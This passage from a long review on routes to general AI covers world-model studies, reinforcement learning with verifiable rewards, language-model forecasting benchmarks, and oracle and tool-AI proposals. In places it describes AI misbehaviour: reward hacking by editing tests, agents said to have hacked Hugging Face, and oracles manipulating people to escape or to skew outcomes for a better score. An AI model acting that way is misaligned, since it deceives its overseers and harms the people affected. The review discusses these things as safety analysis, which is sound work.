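A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also edited the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. If the model used this representation, its predictions should fit the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that could never occur in a legal game.

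*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported that the representation is simpler than it first appeared. It found that the model records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white, and that researchers can then change the predicted moves by adding vectors to the model's internal activations.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the task with seven language models and found that they learned similar representations. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between about 3 and 6 percent. Earlier training on language often increased errors. After training on real championship games, a GPT-2 that had already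 been trained on language made illegal moves 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for one trained from scratch. A few models did slightly better with language training, but overall their knowledge of text did not transfer to Othello.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The evidence against world models comes from a study of planetary orbits. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity, which also applies to moons, tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

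Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each planet's position became a pair of tokens, one for each coordinate, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it a small share of the true values. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A model that had learned the law should need little help to apply it, but this one's predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, and got a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples. One contained a mass but no distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law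 when they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities.

They also tested whether models treat equivalent situations alike. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the simplest case to a frog jumping along a row of lily pads. The model is given only a list of left jumps, right jumps and pauses. Two different lists that leave the frog on the same pad should lead to the same conclusions. Models did well with two pads but got worse as the number rose to five.

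Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real boards. They attribute this to the models having learned little more about the board than they needed to predict legal moves. This fits the result by Richens and colleagues that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step does not need a full model of its environment.

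These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who showed that a model uses information about the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether it relies on the same information when it learns something new, and their results are partly favourable to prediction. They trained models to say which player had more discs, which is easy for anyone who can see the board. A Transformer trained from scratch was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for one that had first learned to predict moves. The world model of the pretrained Transformer may have been incomplete, but it was still very useful for the new task.

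Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 sections and given each section its own token. The tokens did not indicate which sections were neighbours, so the model first had to learn which positions were close together. It never learned this well enough to measure distance accurately, so it could not learn a law that depends on distance.

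Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the positions during training so that the models learned to tolerate errors in their own predictions. Without this step, prediction errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They also varied how many past positions each model received. A model given only the last two represented the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). A model given 100 represented the size and shape of the elliptical orbit instead.

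Transformers can therefore learn Newton's forces, but only if engineers already know to hide most of the earlier trajectory from them. The model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that calculated forces, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the more superficial model, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects lower loss to bring deeper understanding.

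Ellipses work well because the training data contained only orbits. They would not help to predict tides or a falling apple, so a model trained on all three might do better with a general law of gravity. Language models are trained on much more varied text, which includes explanations of Newton's law. Neither experiment tested whether this variety solves the problem. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the orbits of several planets and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining values were poor. The test was small and those models are now old, but it shows that a system trained on text about a law may not recognise when to use it.

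### What developers have added

Few people now use a language model trained only on next-word prediction. Given the question "How do I fix a leaking tap?", such a model might continue with three more questions, as in a list on a web forum. Developers first correct this with instruction tuning, training the model further on examples of requests followed by good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from people's ratings. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with both kinds of training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

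Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They give the model tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with automatic tests. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable, because those attempts scored 0.75 above average, and the tokens in the other six less probable. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

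After this training, the model no longer fits the definition of a predictor very well, because the probabilities it outputs for each token are no longer estimates of what a person would write next. For example, if half the people who answer a question online make the same mistake, an accurate predictor gives that mistake a high probability, but RLVR pushes the probability toward zero.

Other additions leave the parameters unchanged. With tools, the model writes a request for a calculation or a web search, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. With memory, the model saves notes to read later. A harness, the software around the model, can repeat these steps for hours. To repair a program, for example, the harness might give the model the code and the failed tests, apply the model's proposed change, run the tests again and return the results. The model still produces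 one token at a time, but the whole system chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so it is an agent.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came after developers started using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLVR only makes models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do, then most of their ability in these areas comes from training to predict the next word.

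Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this view. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented test with two problems shows how training can improve one measure and damage another:

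| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on its first try, but it can no longer solve problem B at all. Yue and colleagues often found this narrowing in real models. They also found that the untrained model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. By contrast, distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, could add new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that current methods can leave a model unable to solve problems it used to get right occasionally.

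The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a study of individual tokens in which RLVR made a material difference at fewer than 3 percent of positions. The token it promoted was always among the original model's five most likely choices. Some researchers conclude that RLVR cannot go beyond what the original model already contained.

This conclusion is too strong, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, and in that sense already contains every proof that anyone will ever write. A solution should count as within the model's reach only if the model could find it in a realistic number of attempts. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it will solve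 the problem 36 percent of the time. No step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends RLVR in a similar way, arguing that it combines simpler steps into lines of reasoning the original model did not have.

There is also more direct evidence that RLVR can produce new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 falls because developers train too long on problems the model can already solve, and that this fall can hide real gains elsewhere. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in many attempts, including problems from a separate test. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the original model's score. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can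 Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RLVR can go beyond the original model if developers match problems to the model's current ability.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internals of a 1-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, but probes detected mistakes in its reasoning about equally well throughout training. They conclude that RLVR helps a model use its best reasoning without changing that reasoning. However, we wouldn't expect a large internal change to accompany such a small gain in accuracy. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, which is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

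The review finds the most support for an intermediate position, and the other studies are mostly consistent with it. RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and it may produce new abilities on problems just beyond its reach. It is much less likely to help with much harder problems, because the model rarely or never finds a correct answer to reward.

### What this means for the three pathways

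If RLVR mostly draws out abilities that language models already have, these models are a strong example of a pathway by extension. Developers enlarged a narrow predictor until it became broad, then made its abilities easier to use. Further progress would depend mainly on improving prediction with larger models or better data.

If RLVR creates important new abilities, the pathway to general intelligence depends at least partly on the training method. Developers would be combining next-word prediction with learning by trial and error, which AlphaZero had already used in games. In that case, enlarging the predictor alone might never produce the same result.

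Prediction would still be essential in the second case. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game ends in a result, so even terrible players sometimes win. A model that chose 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 20-token proof about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. A model that has learned to predict text writes plausible proofs from the start, and some of them are correct.

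Language models are also a pathway to general intelligence as components of larger systems. Goertzel's test was whether the language model supplies most of the larger system's intelligence and coordinates its other parts. In today's agents it usually does both, since the model's output determines when the agent uses a calculator, what it searches for and what it writes in its notes.

GPT-3 is the strongest evidence that training a system on a narrow prediction task can give it broad abilities, because it gained them through next-word prediction alone. Current systems are much more capable, but this is partly due to reinforcement learning and the software built around them, so their success is weaker evidence of what prediction can do by itself.

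The same additions make Bostrom's concerns more relevant. A model that only predicts text has no goal of its own, although it can write dialogue for a character who has one. Training the model on results and putting it in a harness turns it into an agent. Unlike the irrigation program, this agent can write software, search the internet and persuade people. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were language models with tools.

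Training on results also brings back the problem of specifying goals. A model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests can earn the same reward by changing the tests as by repairing the program.

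## Language models that forecast world events

Some developers use language models to predict elections, wars and oil prices. The model reads the news, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this judgmental forecasting, as opposed to the numerical forecasting of weather or economic data. The questions can be about almost anything, so a good forecaster seems to need the breadth that crime and weather models lack. But it is unclear whether learning to forecast makes a system general or whether a system must already be general to forecast well.

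### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question needs an outcome that people can check later, such as whether a company files to sell shares before 15 March. When the answer is known, the question "resolves" and each forecaster gets a score. The most common is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the same squared loss as in the burglary example, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the real chance is 70 percent, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90 percent gives 0.25.

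A program can have a good average score and still predict rare events poorly. Suppose 1,000 questions ask about possible wars, and ten of the wars break out. A program that always answers 0 gets an average score of 0.010, which looks excellent although it missed every war. A second program answers 50 percent before all ten wars and before ten crises that end peacefully, and 0 otherwise. Its forecasts are far more useful, but its average score is 0.005. That improvement would be hard to notice among thousands of questions on other subjects.

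Yes-or-no questions can also hide how far a forecast misses. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, instead asked language models for a range of possible values and graded the answers with the score that forecasters use for weather ensembles. One test covered 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine. Two weeks ahead, models with higher general capability made better forecasts (rank correlation of 0.64), but 20 weeks ahead they made worse ones (−0.41). Yes-or-no scores on the same outbreaks showed no such reversal.

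The more capable models detected the exponential growth in cases and extended it too far. When Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 price data from Brazil in the 1980s, it wrote that hyperinflation might stabilise but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. On data that grew in a straight line before a crash, more capable models did better.

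### How an AI forecaster works

Scott Alexander asked a program from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The program took five minutes, cost $8 to run, and answered 7 percent, citing 212 sources. A program from a competitor, Preseen, answered 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster said 5 to 10 percent.

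These programs are usually general language models in a harness designed for forecasting. They first search for news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from Cassi AI that breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries and discards old or irrelevant results. For the question about colds, it would help to know how many viruses cause them (more than 200) and how long vaccine trials take.

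The model then reasons about base rates and causes. If 3 of 50 similar health campaigns had succeeded, the base rate would be 6 percent, and the model would adjust this for how the new campaign differs. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own simple bots, whose instructions appear in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each bot must note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The bots are also told that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

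Next, the program makes several estimates and combines them. If five estimates are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 30 percent, the median is 7 percent and the mean is 11 percent. Using the median limits the effect of a single estimate based on a misreading of the question.

The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it considers 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. A common correction, Platt scaling, is

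ln(q / (1 − q)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)) + b,

where p is the original probability, q is the corrected one, and developers choose a and b to fit earlier forecasts. If those forecasts were too cautious, a might be 1.5 and b might be 0, which would turn 20 percent into 11 percent and 80 percent into 89 percent. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Many developers also set upper and lower limits on the probabilities, since one very confident mistake can wipe out the gains from many good forecasts.

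### From poor forecasts to near parity

According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), language models in 2022 were far worse than human experts at questions from forecasting tournaments. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news before reasoning about a question, and its forecasts were nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of a human crowd. They also trained the model on examples of its reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's.

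Researchers now compare AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In a 2015 study, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a contract costs 36 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, the market's probability for that event is about 36 percent.

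In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. The best of them, Cassi AI's system, scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Its overall accuracy was not significantly different from theirs (p = 0.41), which is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

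The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, so they and the models answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how difficult those questions were. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

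### Leaks, copying and easy questions

Testing a model on past events is quick, but the answers can leak. The training data may describe the event, or a search may return an article updated after it. In 2024 a system called 539 appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. Metaculus reports that Halawi could not reproduce this on other questions, and that leaked information was a plausible explanation for the original result.

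Leaked answers can damage training as well as testing. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles and used another model to remove hints of the answer. When they skipped this step, training made their model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

Testing models on events that have not happened yet prevents the answers from leaking, but it does not stop a model from copying other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests.

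ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no access to news, did much better when given the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Many of the questions are also easy. The market price is within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent for about half of them, so a model can score well on these by repeating what nearly everyone already believes.

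However, Dominus found that Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Both had seen a price, but copying it would not explain a better score than the market's. The criticism applies more clearly to the many systems that scored worse than the market.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus addresses these problems by having bots and its best human forecasters, the Pros, predict the same future events. It hides the Pros' forecasts and gives bots only an hour and a half to answer each question. The bots could still look up a related price elsewhere, but they cannot copy the Pros. Metaculus selects its team of ten bots by their results on separate questions, to avoid choosing bots that were merely lucky.

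The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If both teams give 98 percent to something that happens, the score is 0, so an easy question helps neither side. The bots averaged about −1.25 in spring 2026, equivalent to giving such an event 79 percent when the Pros give it 80. A year earlier they averaged −20, equivalent to giving 65.5 percent when the Pros give 80.

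| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring 2026 comparison covered only 99 questions, and the Pros' small lead could have been due to chance. But when Metaculus ranked forecasters individually, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot.

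The Metaculus Cup is a separate four-month competition open to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at only 15 percent.

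The AIs faced hundreds of entrants, but not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as its most popular human tournament, and bots can enter but cannot win prizes. In the previous Cup, only 54 of about 1,130 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. The scoring rewards being close to the right answer for longer, which favours a program that can check the news constantly. Luck also affects the results, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls results like these "more like exhibition results" than stringent contests.

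The Cup and the spring tournament are good evidence that the best AI systems are close to the best people at forecasts a few months ahead, but they do not show that AI is far better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and parity is consistent with that. Astral Codex Ten treats their prediction as a test of whether AI will level off near human ability, and predicts a decisive answer within about two years.

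### Whether forecasting or generality comes first

More generally capable models tend to make better short-range forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 31 models on predicting how simulated strategy games would unfold, which they could not have learned from the news. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the figure for ForecastBench was 0.68. *CivWorldBench* (2026) found a similar relationship with another general index, but in only 11 models.

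A correlation doesn't show which ability produced the other, but the history of these systems suggests that general ability came first. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models for many kinds of work, and other developers then turned them into forecasters. Jeffrey Liang, whose program won the summer Cup, told Hindustan Times that he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He could hardly have done this unless the language models he used already had most of the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability.

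Metaculus estimates that a good purpose-built harness is still worth about nine months of progress in general models. In early 2025, a Metaculus bot with a simple prompt and a general model won the bot tournament, but by spring 2026 the best bot of this kind came only 18th out of 173. Developers had become better at using general models, and those with the best bots also tended to use the newest models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasters.

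Researchers can also train the model itself to forecast. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four attempts to predict an event whose outcome the researchers know but haven't shown it. Suppose the event happened, and the model gave it probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81. Training makes the two attempts above the average more likely and the two below it less likely. A single event can reward overconfidence, but over many events the best policy is to state accurate probabilities.

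The usual reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, gives a lucky guess and a well-founded answer the same reward. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone made their model's confidence less accurate. Rewarding only the Brier score made it explore less on hard questions, so they combined the two. This kind of training makes the model a predictor again in one respect, because it makes the model's stated probabilities more accurate.

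Such training can make a small model competitive with much larger ones. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions, and it matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time and was trained on roughly 2,100 questions. Its error score was only slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 versus 0.256), but it ran at about 5 percent of the cost. Its advantage was concentrated in harder questions, where the market price was between 30 and 70 percent. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

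Some of the gain may come from better research habits. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) trained a small model on records of a larger model's forecasting. The small model's accuracy on new events rose from 34.8 to 42.8 percent, and it used its search tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. Such habits could help with other research tasks, but acquiring them is different from learning a new subject.

There is some evidence of transfer to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues report that their model also became better calibrated on popular tests unrelated to forecasting. Better calibration makes a model more useful to a doctor or an engineer, but it doesn't require more knowledge of medicine or engineering. A model could become better calibrated just by stating lower confidence in its guesses.

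The evidence that forecasting leads to generality would be stronger if a model trained only on resolved questions improved more at mathematics or programming than a copy given the same amount of other training. This could happen, since news provides a constant supply of fresh questions on every subject, and a model can't answer them by remembering its training text. But Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model has a 50 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right even when its reasoning is wrong, which makes the reward noisy.

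The evidence so far suggests that these systems forecast well mainly because they are general. Harnesses and specialised training improve their forecasts, but developers apply these to a language model that already has broad knowledge and can reason about many subjects. Forecasting therefore seems more likely to contribute to general intelligence as a component, or as one more training task, than as a narrow skill that developers could expand until it became general.

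### From forecasts to decisions

Some AI forecasters already influence or make decisions. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. Its $100,000 portfolio gained 6 percent between June and September 2026. A program that places such bets itself is an agent, like the irrigation controller, but betting well falls far short of the broad planning ability that Bostrom's argument requires.

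An agent planning its own actions also needs conditional forecasts, such as how sales would change after a price cut. Astral Codex Ten reported that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of an action. For example, sales might usually rise after price cuts because shops cut prices before holidays, when people would have bought more anyway.

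## Systems meant only to predict: oracles, tools and Scientist AI

An AI forecaster that only reports probabilities leaves the decisions to people. Bostrom's argument assumes a machine with goals of its own, so a machine that could predict almost anything but had no goals might bring many of the benefits of superintelligence without the danger. Researchers have proposed several such machines, but critics doubt that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals, or that people would be content to use it only for predictions.

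### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four types of advanced AI. The examples in the table imagine a city that wants fewer road accidents.

| Type | What it does | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Estimates how many accidents a lower speed limit would prevent |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Retimes the traffic lights on request |
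| Sovereign | Pursues a broad goal indefinitely, without further commands | Runs the roads for years to keep people safe |
| Tool | Calculates, like ordinary software, without pursuing a goal | Ranks road layouts by expected accidents |

An oracle can look like a tool to its users, but it may be an agent whose goal is to give correct answers and whose only possible action is to answer. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's doubts about oracles. An oracle could answer in ways that led people to ask easier questions, or that made the world more predictable. For example, an oracle with the goal of forecasting traffic would do very well in a city under permanent curfew. A rule confining the oracle to its own computer might also fail, because its concept of "inside" could change as it learned more. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its owners dangerous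 power.

People can easily check some answers, such as the prime factors of a large number, but not others, such as advice on how to run an economy.

A tool has no goal, but a powerful one still has to search for solutions, and Bostrom thought the search could be dangerous. He described an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed essential. The program found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. The result was harmless but unintended. A much more capable search might find solutions that involve deceiving people, or might include steps to get more computing power for itself.

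### Karnofsky's proposal and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the argument. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes that route, the program has no goal that would be served by tricking her into taking it.

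In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and some alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and that general AI could work the same way.

One reply is that people may not notice the harm in a plan that such a machine displays. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool that has to find ways to prevent human suffering and produces two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first, but a real plan might have thousands of steps and a harmful side effect that the summary left out. Gwern cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who points out that a summary might omit a plan's most important drawback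 or present the plan in its most attractive light. People also check a tool's work less carefully once they trust it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reclassifies Karnofsky's proposed tool AI as a "planning Oracle" that does not modify itself. Google Maps is a weak comparison for such a system because Google Maps considers only routes along existing roads, so even its worst suggestion only wastes time. A general planner's options would include almost anything people can do, and its programmers would have to specify what makes a plan good and which consequences its users need to know about. Karnofsky's separation removes the machine's reason to deceive, but goals remain difficult to specify.

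### The incentive to build agents

Gwern accepts that tools may be safer but argues that people will replace them with agents anyway. The first reason is economic. As software improves, its owner loses more by keeping a person involved. If a program takes ten seconds to choose a trade and a person takes another ten to approve it, removing the person makes each trade twice as fast. If better software chooses in a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes each trade about a thousand times as fast.

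People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs to help choose moves. At first the players contributed meaningfully, but by about 2007, according to Gwern, they increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

Second, agents may learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic somewhere on a scale of 1,024 doses. A system that chooses its own tests can find the lowest toxic dose in 10 tests by trying the middle dose, discarding half the possibilities and repeating. If the test results instead arrive in random order, a system will need about 680 on average to see both the highest safe dose and the lowest toxic one. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

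The economic argument is the stronger one. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the change, but companies would still gain by removing the delay. The argument about learning shows only that a system should choose its own data or calculations. A program that chooses which dose to test next doesn't need a goal that extends beyond the experiment, and a laboratory can run the test.

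In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether general AI has to be a single agent. He describes general intelligence as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. For a bridge project, one service might draw designs, another estimate costs and a third check the design against safety rules. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI research could accelerate without any one system rewriting itself. Some services might be agents, but general ability would not depend on one agent with a single lasting goal.

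One objection is that somebody has to coordinate the services, and Gwern's economic argument applies to this job too. If a person takes a day to pass each design from one service to the next, a company will want software to do it. Bounded programs can also have unexpected effects together, as the trading programs did in the flash crash. And developers have found it efficient to train one language model for many tasks instead of building a separate system for each, which counts against a world of mostly specialised services. A company can still give a general model a bounded job and end the session when the job is done. Companies could therefore organise AI as Drexler describes, but competition may not favour it.

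### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence events without having a goal, because people act on its forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is crime forecasts used to direct police patrols.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a bank run becomes

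f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table gives the results for six forecasts. The last column is the expected Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-consistent, which means that each is correct once people have read it, but only 10 and 90 are stable. If the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast to match the actual probability, it ends at 10 percent when it starts at 30, and at 90 percent when it starts at 70. A forecast just above or below 60 moves further from 60 with each correction.

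The two stable forecasts are equally accurate and get the same score, but the bank probably survives one and fails after the other. A system designed only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. The best score in this example comes from announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger but makes a run so likely that the forecast is rarely wrong. A predictor that took account of its own influence and maximised its score would therefore help to destroy the bank, even if accuracy were its only goal.

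Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that normally rewards honesty, not just the Brier score, can favour a dishonest forecast in some situation where the forecast changes the outcome. When the event is yes-or-no and the forecast has limited influence on it, they can design a score whose best forecast is as close as they like to a self-consistent one. With three or more possible outcomes, no score can guarantee this. But they find that some procedures, including repeated correction of the kind described above, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so.

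Some situations have no stable forecast. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it empty, but they may fill it if the app predicts an empty road. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining the model on the latest outcome makes its forecast switch between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that retraining settles on a stable model if small changes in the model have only small effects on the outcomes and the loss function meets certain conditions.

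*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, in a certain sense, social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them. It also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the bank example, a newspaper could publish a 90 percent chance of failure, see the bank fail, and claim an excellent forecasting record.

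### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's remedy is to reward an oracle only for forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, an extremely intelligent oracle that would manipulate people into releasing it if this increased its reward. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read its answer. In symbols, the reward is

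R = I × S(F, o),

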